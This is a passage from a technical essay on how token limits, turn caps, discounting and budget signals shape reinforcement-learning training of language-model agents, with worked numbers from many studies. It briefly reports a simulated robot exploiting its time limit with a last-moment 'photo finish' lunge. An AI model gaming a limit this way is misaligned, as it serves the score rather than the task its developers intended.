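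In the same run, the limit started slack and became binding without anyone changing it. The truncation rate was 3% in the first rounds, but by round 40 the limit was no longer harmless.

A fall in average length isn't always a response to the limit, either. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the average answer from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 on tests with a 32K-token limit, and reduced truncation from 22.55% to 6.54%. If each truncated answer counts as the full 32K, the answers that finished averaged about 6,000 tokens both before and after training, so nearly all of the reduction came from answers that used to run to the limit and now stopped earlier. Training on mathematics or code also reduced truncation, so the effect didn't depend on one kind of task.

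### What a lower limit removes

The main benefit of a low limit is efficiency. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently*, training with the 8,192-token limit improved token efficiency by 71% over the original model, with no length penalty in the reward. Accuracy held up worst on the hardest problems, such as those from AIME, because their solutions are often long and run furthest past the limit.

The truncation rate alone doesn't show whether a limit suits a model, since a model that never hits the limit may have given up reasoning. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents each prepare a language model for the same five-hour stage of reinforcement learning. Answers can be up to 16,384 tokens long, and truncated answers score zero. An agent built on Kimi K3 trained its model on long reasoning traces without teaching it to finish them, and 78% of the model's answers to competition mathematics problems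 were cut off. Agents built on Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol removed the reasoning and trained their models on short final answers. This eliminated truncation, but the models scored only 0.09–0.11 on the mathematics test.

Longer answers also reduced the number of updates here, because the stage lasted a fixed five hours. The trainer completed about 90 updates with long answers, compared with 200–250 with short ones. Longer answers can therefore slow learning even if the limit never cuts them off. This slowdown doesn't lower the reward for any individual answer, so the reward gives the model no reason to avoid it. It does affect the developer, who may respond by lowering the limit.

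A low limit can save less computing than it seems to. Suppose 20% of answers hit a 64K-token limit and the rest average 30K tokens. If the trainer filters out the truncated answers, about 35% of the generated tokens never enter the loss. Raising the limit lengthens some answers but lets more of them finish and enter the loss.

### Raising the limit in stages

Several projects start with a short limit and raise it as training goes on. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepScaleR, an open project to train a reasoning model, raised its limit from 8K tokens to 16K and then 24K, and its performance improved at each step. Skywork-OR1 also raised its limit in stages, up to 32K. With this approach, most rollouts in the first stage take little compute, and the model trains under the longer limit only after it has learned something under the shorter one.

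More training under a constant limit would also improve the model at each stage, so the sequence alone doesn't show that raising the limit caused the improvement. But the Nvidia comparison described earlier included a model that skipped the short stage, and it scored about five points lower on AIME 2025.

Starting training with a low token limit risks teaching the model to think less. If the limit is 8K and overruns are scored as failures, the model stops using the careful 9,000-token method from the earlier example. The method would earn its reward once the limit rises to 16K, but by then the model may rarely try it. This concern is strongest for a model that has already learned to reason at length from examples, because a model that starts out writing short answers has few long methods to lose.

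Rufus-Air learned from examples of up to 120K tokens before any reinforcement learning, and the reasoning stage then limited it to 30K. Its AIME accuracy fell by 2.8 points on the 2025 problems and 2.6 on the 2026 ones, while its score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose by 5.3 points. The fall in AIME accuracy is consistent with the argument, but the same model's score on AIME 2025 varied by 4.6 points between repeated tests. In the next stage, on coding problems with a 64K limit, more than a tenth of its answers exceeded 60K tokens, twice the reasoning stage's limit. The reasoning stage may not have discouraged long answers, because the trainer filtered out overruns instead of scoring them as failures. Alternatively, the model may have learned to be brief on mathematics but not on code.

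Whether to raise the limit should depend on how many answers hit it and how close they are to finishing, not on the average length. According to the survey, Light-R1, another open reasoning project, allowed 24K tokens while its answers settled at about 9K, and *DAPO*'s answers settled at around 5K. An average well below the limit doesn't rule out frequent truncation. If a tenth of answers hit a 24K limit and the others average 7,300 tokens, the overall average is still about 9K. The truncated answers would probably come from the hardest problems, where a long setup would be most useful.

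### Do short habits last?

Training under a tight token limit can make a model less accurate when users later allow it more tokens. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) has the clearest evidence of this harm. Its method replaces the checker with a critic, a second network that scores each attempt, finished or not. In an experiment with a 1,024-token limit, almost no answers finished. Over the run, the share of problems solved within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy with the full budget of 12,288 tokens fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

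This happened even though, by the earlier derivation, scoring an overrun at its chance of success with more time should have removed the penalty for taking longer. The critic's average score was about 0.4 above the share of problems solved, which at the start puts it close to the 49% that the model could solve with room to finish. But this scoring works only while the critic is accurate. With almost no finished answers to check it against, training can favor unfinished text that the critic scores highly, whether or not that text leads to a correct answer. The damage may therefore have come from the critic as much as from the limit, and a run with the ordinary checker might have gone differently. With a 4,096-token limit, many answers were still unfinished but looked more like those the critic had learned from, and its average score was only 0.014 above the solve rate.

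Coding agents offer an indirect comparison. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, with and without written guidance during training. One kind of guidance nearly gave the answer, including the names of the functions to change. It shortened rollouts by 40.8% compared with ordinary training and raised the success rate during training. A second kind explained only the principle behind the repair and shortened rollouts by 14.5%. In tests without guidance, the model trained with the first kind had an average success rate of 32.7% over three sets of bugs, compared with 38.3% for the model trained with the second. The first kind had let the model skip finding the faulty code during training, but in the tests it had to find that code itself.

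Hints, like limits, can make short attempts the successful ones during training. A limit that rules out a long search for the cause of a bug would also leave the model with little practice at searching.

Tang, Tao and colleagues also found that when they kept the agent's tools fixed in the second half of training, it ran fewer tests on its own repairs, although it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. Undiscounted training with a pass-or-fail reward would produce this decline under a limit, because testing a repair that is already right adds no reward and uses up turns and context. The decline could also mean that more repairs were right the first time. A second model then changed the tool that prepares the repair for submission so that the tool ran the related tests automatically. The agent had to take this step anyway, so the tests used almost no extra turns. With this and other changes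 to the tools, average accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 41.9% with the old ones.

### When the context window stops ending the rollout

For agents that search the web or work in a codebase, the context window usually fills with tool output. *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) found that tool results were typically five to ten times as long as the model's own text, and that a 32K window filled after only 10 to 15 turns. Even with a 128K window, most failures on a hard web-search test occurred when the window was full. The model often recognized that it hadn't found the answer and was still trying to search when the limit stopped it.

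Their solution is a sliding window. Once five tool results have built up, the program replaces the oldest with a short note that the agent can run the tool again if it needs the output. The program keeps everything the model wrote. They report that an agent can then work for nearly 100 turns within 32K tokens.

Suppose each turn adds about 240 tokens of the model's own text and 2,400 tokens of tool output. Without a sliding window, a 32,000-token limit allows 12 turns. If a sliding window keeps only the five latest tool results visible, they take up 12,000 tokens, and the remaining 20,000 hold the model's text from about 83 turns. Each extra turn then permanently uses 240 tokens instead of 2,640, and a ten-turn setup takes about 12% of the available turns instead of more than 80%.

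The sliding window also changes how much each setup step shortens the rollout. Without the window, a command that prints a 5,000-token log shortens the rest of the rollout by about two turns. When old results are dropped, the log's size hardly matters after a few turns, so the agent has less reason to write a script that trims the output. The agent can also lose what it learned during setup. If it reads a design document on turn 3 and needs a detail on turn 40, it must have written the detail down or read the document again. A file that the agent saves to disk, such as a test, stays available without using any context.

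*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the findings in a summary instead. When the research agent's context passes 16K tokens, another model condenses the whole history into a list of facts the agent has checked, claims that other sources contradict, and points that still need checking. The agent continues in a fresh window that starts with this list. Xie and colleagues argue that deleting old material would force the agent to rediscover facts it had already verified. Tang, Xiang and colleagues object that summaries lose detail and that the training can't improve the separate model that writes them. Both objections matter for preparation, since the value of an early step depends on how much of its result survives until the agent needs it.

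Because the model never sees the whole rollout at once, Xie and colleagues split each rollout into sessions at each summary and train on the sessions separately. Every session receives the advantage of the complete rollout, so the searches in the first session get credit for a good report in the last. Splitting the rollouts let them train on more than 200,000 tokens per rollout with 16 processors that would otherwise have run out of memory.

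They calculate the advantage over rollouts, not over sessions. Suppose one success spans nine sessions and one failure ends within a single session. Comparing the two rollouts gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the trainer instead treated the sessions as ten separate attempts, the mean reward would be 0.9, and the advantages would be +0.33 for each session of the success and −3 for the failure. Long successes would then get less credit per token because of their length, which would bring back an unintended penalty on time.

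Once the context window no longer limits a rollout, the turn cap and total compute still do. Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained with at most 60 turns and 40,000 tokens per rollout, then tested with up to 100 turns. Xie and colleagues trained with at most 100 turns and report that their agent continued for more than 200 when allowed, so the training cap didn't make it stop at around 100. Each session looks much the same to the model wherever it falls in the rollout, which may explain this.

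Neither result shows whether the agents use the extra turns as well as an agent trained with a higher cap would. A turn cap can remove a slow method from training even if the model keeps working past the cap when given more turns. One could test this by training two copies of an agent, one with 60 turns and one with 200, then giving both 200 turns on the same tasks and counting how often each prepares before starting the main work.

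## What do experiments with an explicit discount show?

The runs in the previous section varied the limit and left γ at 1. A few teams have trained language models with a discount, and their results look contradictory. A discount shortened answers to mathematics problems by about a fifth with almost no loss of accuracy, and with one, a small model learned to search efficiently for a hidden number. On longer tasks with many tool calls, a discount lowered the success rate by up to 13 points. Part of the difference comes from how each team added the discount to its training method.

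### One advantage for the whole rollout

Group-relative training gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, whereas a discount gives each turn a different return, smallest at the first turn. Turning these returns into advantages requires an estimate of the expected return at each turn. The other rollouts in the group don't provide this directly, because by turn 12 each has reached a different situation. Sampling new rollouts from every turn would provide it, but would take far more rollouts.

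In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) present an open collection of environments for training agents. They say the usual workaround, which treats the whole interaction as a single action, effectively fixes γ at 1 and so removes the incentive to solve a problem quickly.

A trainer can still discount the rollout as a whole, as in the earlier example of four attempts at one problem. It multiplies the final reward R of an n-turn rollout by γ^(n−1) before computing the group's mean. This lets group-relative training favor rollouts with fewer turns, but it can't give different turns different credit.

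The two methods also weight the turns differently. If the goal is to maximize the expected value of γ^(n−1) · R, the correct update weights every turn by γ^(n−1) · R. Per-turn returns, which are γ^(n−t) · R at turn t, leave out a factor of γ^(t−1), so they give late turns too much weight for that goal. With γ = 0.95 and a successful 30-turn rollout, per-turn returns give the last turn a weight of 1 and the first turn 0.23, while scaling the whole reward gives every turn 0.23.

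Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a web-research agent trained with the per-turn version. Its training method, REINFORCE, weights each step by its own return and needs no group. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i gets the final reward times γ^(T−i), so the last step gets the full reward and the first step gets more when the rollout is short. The agent still takes 23 reasoning steps per task on average. In an early experiment, a model trained with a system for discarding old documents took 30% more steps and performed better, so extra steps could help despite the decay. Moonshot AI gives neither the value of γ nor results without the decay, so we can't tell how much the decay shortened the rollouts.

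### A very mild discount

Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO on mathematics and discounted the whole reward for a correct answer once per reasoning token, but not for tokens in the final answer. When they also discounted for the final answer's tokens, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point because the model sometimes dropped formatting tags that the checker needed, or zeros at the end of long numbers.

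| Model and test | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 | 170 | 91.06% | 91.07% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125 | 109 | 80.87% | 81.07% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 | 385 | 64.80% | 64.55% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 | 258 | 24.48% | 24.75% |

The token limits were 786 for GSM8K and 2,048 for MATH, at least three times the average answer length. Limits this loose give a model little reason to shorten a typical answer, and the undiscounted models kept giving longer answers. The discount shortened answers that were already well below the limit, as the earlier derivation predicts.

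Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy takes the shortest route among those with the highest chance of success. Below some threshold, it gives up accuracy for speed, as in the ten-turn setup example. The threshold is higher when a step is slow and its benefit is small. If 1,000 tokens of preparation raise accuracy from 90% to 91%, γ must be above about 0.99999 per token for the preparation to be worthwhile. A trainer who uses one γ for many tasks has to set it above the highest threshold among them.

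The discounts they tried on GSM8K with a small Qwen3 model were far milder than that. The strongest reduced the reward by a fraction of 0.0000005 per token, so a 600-token answer kept 99.97% of its reward. At that rate, adding 20,000 tokens lowers the reward as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. Yet the stronger settings in this range reliably shortened answers and could lower accuracy.

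Such small discounts probably had an effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt at a problem is correct, this division turns tiny differences in reward into a ranking by length, as it does with the soft overlong penalty. In these groups, the size of γ matters mainly through the small constant that trainers add to avoid dividing by zero. The effective penalty for length may therefore have been much larger than γ suggests, and may have grown as the model solved more problems on every attempt.

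The equal accuracy in the table is also partly due to how the researchers chose the runs. For each model and dataset, they reported the discounted run with the shortest answers among those that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. They also penalized large changes to the model, since a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The results show that some discount can shorten these answers without reducing accuracy, but a trainer has to search for it.

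### Guessing a number

Liu, Sims and colleagues varied the discount γ in a game where a model with 1.7 billion parameters guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. They used REINFORCE and normalized the returns over all the turns in a batch, which allows any discount. Smaller γ led to fewer turns. At γ = 0.9 the agent learned binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time.

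They give the best possible number of turns as log₂(50), about 5.6. This is approximate, since binary search over 50 numbers takes 4.9 guesses on average and at most 6.

In Liu, Sims and colleagues' example at γ = 0.999, the agent used all ten guesses and repeated a number it had already tried. They attribute this to the lack of an incentive to finish early, but the ten-guess limit already provided some incentive, because an agent that runs out of guesses never finds the number. The agent hadn't learned from the limit, which fits the earlier point that a limit gives evidence about speed less often than a discount does.

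Training with a turn cap can teach binary search only if the cap is tight. A player who splits the range into one-third and two-thirds, instead of halves, needs at most eight guesses. Under a cap of ten, this player and one who halves the range both always win, so undiscounted training favors neither. Under a cap of six, only the player who halves the range always wins. Liu, Sims and colleagues say that teams using GRPO tune the cap for this reason. Their example is SimpleTIR (Xue and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to reason with tools, which needed a strict turn limit to get efficient behavior. Tuning a cap this way requires a good idea of how long the task should take, whereas a discount rewards speed without that knowledge.

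For most tasks, nobody knows the length of the shortest solution, and a turn limit close to that length can hurt the trained model's performance. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text-adventure quests with a known four-step solution. They varied the turn limit and measured the share of quests the trained model completed.

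| Turn cap | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 55% |
| 8 | 9% | 73% |
| 12 | 15% | 80% |
| 16 | 17% | 88% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that the benefit of raising the step cap levels off at eight steps, twice the length of the shortest solution. But their results show a further gain of 15 points between 8 and 16 steps, so the agent was still using the extra steps to explore. The untrained model also did better with a higher cap, so part of the gain comes simply from having more steps in the test.

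For a separate 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, raising the cap from 10 to 40 tool calls and the token limit from about 3,000 to 6,000 lifted the trained model's score from 3% to 22%, while the untrained model stayed at 3–4%. Because both limits changed together, the experiment doesn't show which one had kept the score low.

The number game is a poor test of whether a discount discourages preparation, because it has no separate setup step. Every guess gathers information and might also win, and the first guess has a 1-in-50 chance whatever it is. The fastest strategy is also the most informative, so there is no useful preparation for a preference for speed to remove. The game also gives intermediate rewards, and γ changes how much those count.

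### A stronger discount on longer tasks

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a discount on tasks that need preliminary steps. In AppWorld, an agent carries out requests across several simulated apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and turning off the others. Automatic checks decide whether the final state is right. The agent often has to look things up before it changes anything, and lookups don't pass any of the checks.

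Their method runs the checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any change in the share that pass. A completed task earns 1, plus up to 0.5 for progress. Each turn's advantage combines a trajectory-level part, which compares the attempt's total score with those of the other seven attempts in the group, and a turn-level part, which compares the return from that turn onward with the average over all turns in the group.

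They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with γ = 1 and with γ = 0.95, three times per setting. Only the turn-level part used the discount. They also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Training method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no turn-level part | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
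| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| ProCredit, discount in all-success groups only | 71.7 ± 3.8 | 73.6 ± 2.0 | 74.3 ± 3.0 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 in all groups | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |

Removing the discount added about 3 points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13 at 35B. With three runs per setting, the gain is about twice its standard error at 4B and about three times at the larger sizes. The discounted method did worse than plain GRPO at 9B and 35B, so at those sizes the discount more than canceled the benefit of rewarding progress. The same discount lowered the score of GiGPO, a second method that credits individual turns, by 17 points at 35B and 6 at 9B, but did not lower it at 4B.

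A discount of 0.95 per turn is severe for tasks of this length. In the earlier example, the ten-turn setup stopped being worthwhile at a milder discount of 0.972. A discount of 0.95 is equivalent to an interruption after 20 turns on average, and the agents in AppWorld typically needed 16 to 34. GiGPO already used 0.95 by default, with no other values tested, and Ma and colleagues tried no milder setting.

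They call the effect a length tax and state it as a proposition. Inserting one turn that leaves the environment unchanged lowers every earlier turn's return by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. Each extra turn therefore removes 5% of that value at γ = 0.95 and nothing at γ = 1. As in the earlier derivation, each turn of delay multiplies later rewards by γ, but here rewards can also arrive along the way. The proposition leaves out the turn cap. All of these runs stopped an attempt after 50 turns, so even at γ = 1 an extra turn leaves the return unchanged only if the attempt still finishes in time.

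A discount lowers the return more in longer attempts. For example, if two successful attempts last 8 and 16 turns and each passes three checks at the same relative points, the first turn of either has a return of 1.5 without a discount. At γ = 0.95, that return is 1.11 in the shorter attempt and 0.79 in the longer one.

With the discount, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92–94% of real training groups where every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, that share fell to 5–16%. With eight attempts per group, chance would give 12.5%.

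Training with the discount produced rollouts 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B, while training at γ = 1 produced rollouts about as long as GRPO's. The next table splits the test tasks by difficulty, which Ma and colleagues judged by how often GRPO-trained models solved them.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
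| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues say that easy tasks had few turns to spare and lost almost nothing, while medium and hard tasks lost steps they needed. That holds for the 4B model, but the 9B model also lost nearly 7 points on easy tasks, although it lost more on medium and hard ones. On hard tasks, its success rate halved as its attempts became 23% shorter. Shorter attempts are less likely to hit the 50-turn cap, which should have helped on these tasks, so the harm from losing turns must have outweighed that benefit. Ma and colleagues don't identify the missing turns, which may have been lookups, checks before declaring the task complete, or second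 attempts after an error.

### Time preference or misplaced credit?

The discount in these runs also changed each turn's share of the credit within an attempt, which could lower performance even if the model had no incentive to finish sooner.

Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed in exactly 30 turns, so there is nothing to learn about speed. Leaving out the progress rewards, every turn has an advantage of zero at γ = 1. At γ = 0.95, the average discounted return over the 30 turns is 0.52. The first turn's return is 0.23, giving it an advantage of −0.30, and the last turn gets +0.48. The update makes whatever the model did in the first 17 turns less likely, although every attempt succeeded. Over many samples these effects cancel, because any other action on the first turn would have received the same negative advantage. In a group of eight they add noise, which may be one reason the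 discounted runs varied so much more from one to the next at the larger sizes.

The preference for speed was weaker than γ = 0.95 suggests, because the trajectory-level part of the advantage had no discount. In a group where half the attempts succeed, that part puts a success about 2 points above a failure. The discounted final reward adds only 0.23 at the first turn of a 30-turn success and 0.14 at the first turn of a 40-turn success. Ten extra turns of setup therefore reduce the value of a success by about 4%, and they are worthwhile if they raise the success rate from 60% to 63%. Under a pure discount of 0.95, the rate would have to rise to 100%.

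In groups where every attempt succeeds, the trajectory-level part is zero and the discount ranks attempts by length alone. These groups do not appear to have caused most of the loss. When Ma and colleagues kept the discount in them and removed it from all the others, they recovered 3, 5 and 9 points, at least half of the loss at each size. In the other groups, the time penalty was small wherever some attempts succeeded, so misplaced credit or noise probably accounts for part of the loss.

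This especially affects lookups. At γ = 1, a turn that changes nothing gets the same credit as the next turn, so a lookup gets full credit for the success it leads to. At γ = 0.95, its return is 5% lower than the next turn's, and a lookup ten turns before the first passed check has a return 40% lower than the turn that passed it. Part of this reduction is a real penalty for delay, and part comes from the weighting that favors late turns.

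In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Every attempt has a fixed number of turns, four in the final run, and the model revises its program on each one. Since no attempt has fewer turns than another, γ can't favor shorter attempts and only divides credit among the turns.

The trainer treats each turn as a separate sample, compares it with all the other turns for the same task, and rewards it with its program's score plus the discounted scores of later versions. Suppose the first draft fails and scores 0, the second scores 0.8 and the third 1.5. At γ = 0.8, the failed draft gets 1.6, more than the final program's 1.5. At γ = 0.4, it gets 0.56. Baronio and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best over eight turns of revision, although the resulting model did worse on its first try. The experiment also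 shows that group comparisons can work with a per-turn discount. Ma and colleagues had cited GEM and the *Practitioner's Guide* as saying the two are incompatible, although their own method also combines them.

Baronio and colleagues, by contrast, found that a length penalty made training worse. They also had to raise the response limit from 16,000 to 22,000 tokens partway through the run, as the model attempted more sophisticated programs.

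### What a cleaner comparison would hold fixed

A better experiment would train the same model in three ways. The first version would have no discount and a cap so high that almost no attempt reaches it. The second would have no discount and a tight cap, with overruns scored as failures. The third would have the high cap and a discount. Comparing the second and third would separate the effect of the discount from that of the tight cap. The AppWorld runs could not do this because both settings had the same 50-turn cap.

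The discounted version should scale the final reward of the whole rollout, as Ayoub and colleagues did, so that γ does not also change how credit is divided among turns. The trainer should subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise the strength of the discount would depend on how many attempts in a group succeed. Researchers would also need to choose γ and the tight cap so that a ten-turn delay reduces expected reward by the same amount under both, averaged over the training tasks. If the discount were severe and the cap loose, the comparison would only show the effect of that difference in severity.

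Ayoub and colleagues increased the number of rollouts for their discounted runs so that the discounted and undiscounted runs trained on about the same number of tokens, and this experiment should do the same. All versions should then be evaluated on the same test with a high cap. The discounted AppWorld runs differed from each other by several points, so three runs per setting would be too few to detect a small effect.

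The tasks would include an optional setup step known to be useful, such as writing a test before a repair. Some tasks would fit easily within the tight cap even with the setup, and others would barely fit without it. The researchers would count how often each model does the setup and how often it succeeds at the task. If the discount is strong enough to outweigh the benefit of the setup, the discounted model should do it less on both kinds of task. The model trained under a tight cap should do it less only on the long tasks, provided it can distinguish them from the short ones. If it also skips the setup on short tasks, it has learned a general habit of hurrying, even though the reward on those tasks did not favor hurrying.

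## Does the model know how much budget is left?

To hurry only on tasks with a tight budget, a model must be able to tell early on how much budget it has. In the earlier example, the work takes 21 to 60 turns, and ten turns of setup raise the success rate from 60% to 80%. Suppose the trainer caps half the attempts at 40 turns and the rest at 70. An agent that can see the cap does the setup only when the cap is 70, while an agent that can't see it has to use the same policy for both.

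| Agent | Expected reward, 40-turn cap | Expected reward, 70-turn cap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the cap and adapts | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Always does the setup | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Never does the setup | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If the agent can't see its cap, its best fixed policy here is to prepare every time. If the short cap applied to three-quarters of attempts, the best fixed policy would be never to prepare (0.375 against 0.35 for always preparing), and the agent would lose 20 points on every attempt with the long cap, as it would under a severe discount. An agent still running at turn 41 can infer that its cap is 70, but by then it has already decided whether to prepare.

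### Limits that belong to the task

Pardo and colleagues, who devised the queue of cars described earlier, argue that a trainer must first decide what a time limit is for. Some limits are part of the task, and the agent should do as well as it can before time runs out. Others only make training practical, for example by resetting a robot often so it practices from many positions. When the limit is part of the task, they add the remaining time to the agent's input.

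Their simplest example is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to state B and earn 1. It cannot leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. If the episode lasts T steps, jumping on step t earns 1 − (T − t) in total. With ten steps, a jump on the last step earns 1, a jump one step earlier earns 0 and a jump on the first step earns −8. An agent that can observe how many steps remain learns to stay for nine steps and then jump.

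Without a clock, every moment in state A looks the same, so the agent has to follow the same rule at each step. Pardo and colleagues conclude that its best policy is to stay in place forever, for a total of 0. (A two-step episode is an exception, because jumping with probability one half earns 0.25 on average. From three steps up, no fixed jumping probability beats staying.)

If the same agent assumed that the episode ended with constant probability h at each step, the limit would be equivalent to a discount. After a jump it would expect (1 − h)/h further steps in B, so jumping would be worthwhile only if h were above one half, and then it would be worthwhile on the first step. The agent would therefore jump at once or never, with no reason to wait for a later step.

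In the queue of cars, a driver who can't see the clock can do best by choosing at random between waiting and overtaking. Suppose the car reaches the place next to the exit with three moves left. Always waiting succeeds 87.5% of the time and always overtaking 88.8%. The best fixed rule is to overtake at random about half the time, which succeeds 90.4% of the time. A driver who can see the clock waits twice, overtakes only on the last move, and succeeds 95% of the time, so not seeing the clock nearly doubles the failure rate, from 5% to 9.6%. Under a discount, mixing the two actions gains nothing.

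Pardo and colleagues also tested agents on 19 simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing. They trained them with PPO, a standard method in which a second network predicts future reward. With γ = 0.99, agents that couldn't see the time often kept up at first with those that could, then stopped improving, because agents hit the time limit more often as they get better. With γ = 1, the performance of the agents that couldn't see the time often collapsed.

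The difference arises because the predicted return depends more on the time remaining when rewards are discounted less. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, for 1,000 steps. Without a discount, it has 1,000 points still to come at the start and 100 when 100 steps remain, although its posture may be identical at both moments. With γ = 0.99, the two figures are 100 and 63. Group-relative training has no value network that must predict these figures, so a language model shouldn't suffer the same collapse. But Pardo and colleagues point out that methods that learn from complete outcomes also fail the Last Moment problem if they aren't given the time remaining.

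Agents that could see how much time was left learned to exploit the time limit. For example, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, though it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish".

### Limits that only serve training

If the robot is supposed to keep hopping indefinitely, leaping forward just before the time limit is a fault. For this case, Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping. When time runs out, the trainer counts the future reward predicted from the state the agent has reached, instead of counting zero. If the episode ends for a real reason, such as a fall, the trainer still counts no future reward.

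In the small grid world, with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, this change made the agent always head for the more valuable goal, however far away it was. An agent trained on Hopper with episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, yet the agent far outperformed the standard method in tests of 1,000 steps.

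The equivalent for a language model is to score a cut-off rollout at its chance of success with more time. By the earlier derivation, this removes the penalty for slow steps. Pardo and colleagues caution that the method needs reliable predictions, and that short episodes from a fixed starting point may never reach some situations the agent must learn about. Language-model rollouts always start from the prompt, so under a tight limit they never reach the late stages of long tasks. The critic described earlier had a similar problem under its 1,024-token limit. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state, which for a coding agent could mean starting some rollouts from half-finished repairs.

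### What the rollout itself reveals

Under a single fixed limit, an agent doesn't need a countdown, because the time it has used determines the time it has left. A language model's input includes its own earlier text, so under *DAPO*'s limit of 20,480 tokens, it could learn that an answer 18,000 tokens long is close to being cut off. It doesn't need an exact count for this to affect its behavior.

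This fails when the limit changes. Several of the training runs described earlier raised their limits in stages, and a habit of finishing at turn 35 makes sense under a cap of 40 but leaves more than half the turns unused under a cap of 80. A wall-clock timeout is harder to learn, since the text usually doesn't record how many seconds each command took. Summarizing the history also removes the evidence of how long the agent has been working. After deployment, users set their own limits, which the model can't infer from its training.

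### Stating the budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a small module that shows an agent its budget and needs no extra training. The module gives the agent brief advice on using tools at different budget levels, then adds a note each round with the number of calls used and left for each tool. According to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), that study found that more tool calls alone didn't improve a search agent's performance, but reporting the budget could help large models when the agent also had strategies for planning and checking its work.

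Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and Oxford, tested whether training can teach this. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld's simulated apps, with budgets on tokens, tool calls or turns. They drew each budget at random, independently of the task, so it gave no hint about the task's difficulty. At every turn the agent read its total and remaining budget in plain words. They used no discount, "so any pressure to finish early comes from the budget" and from the penalties for exceeding it. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, which avoids the magnified length differences described earlier.

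Most of their rewards let the agent continue past its budget and then adjust its score. In the five shown in the table, an attempt that stays within budget scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Reward | Success over budget | Failure over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 |
| Rate | 1 minus a learned price of at most 1 | minus the same price |
| Linear-Mag | falls in a straight line with the overspend | falls in a straight line with the overspend |
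| Exp-Mag | shrinks exponentially with the overspend | 0 |

Gate gives the same rewards as a plain hard limit. Linear-Mag is the *DAPO* ramp moved to start at the stated budget, and Exp-Mag is a discount that starts there. These rewards measure the excess as a fraction of the budget, so ten extra turns count as 50% on a 20-turn budget and 10% on a 100-turn one. When a late success still scores above a late failure, training can use attempts that solve the task too slowly. This helps most when few attempts finish in time.

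Training with penalties for overspending substantially raised success within the budget, compared with the untrained models and with models trained on task success alone. The latter saw the same budget messages, but their reward didn't depend on the budget, so seeing the remaining budget was not enough to produce this gain in models of this size. The agents trained with penalties also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training and to how hard the task was.

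The reward whose penalty rises along an S-shaped curve once the agent is over budget most often gave the highest success at a particular budget, while Gate-Neg generally kept the most attempts within budget. The Gate-Neg result fits the earlier reasoning that when overrunning scores −1, the agent does better to submit in time, even if its answer is certain to fail. Lamb and colleagues used one shared random seed within each setting, so rewards with similar results might rank differently in a rerun.

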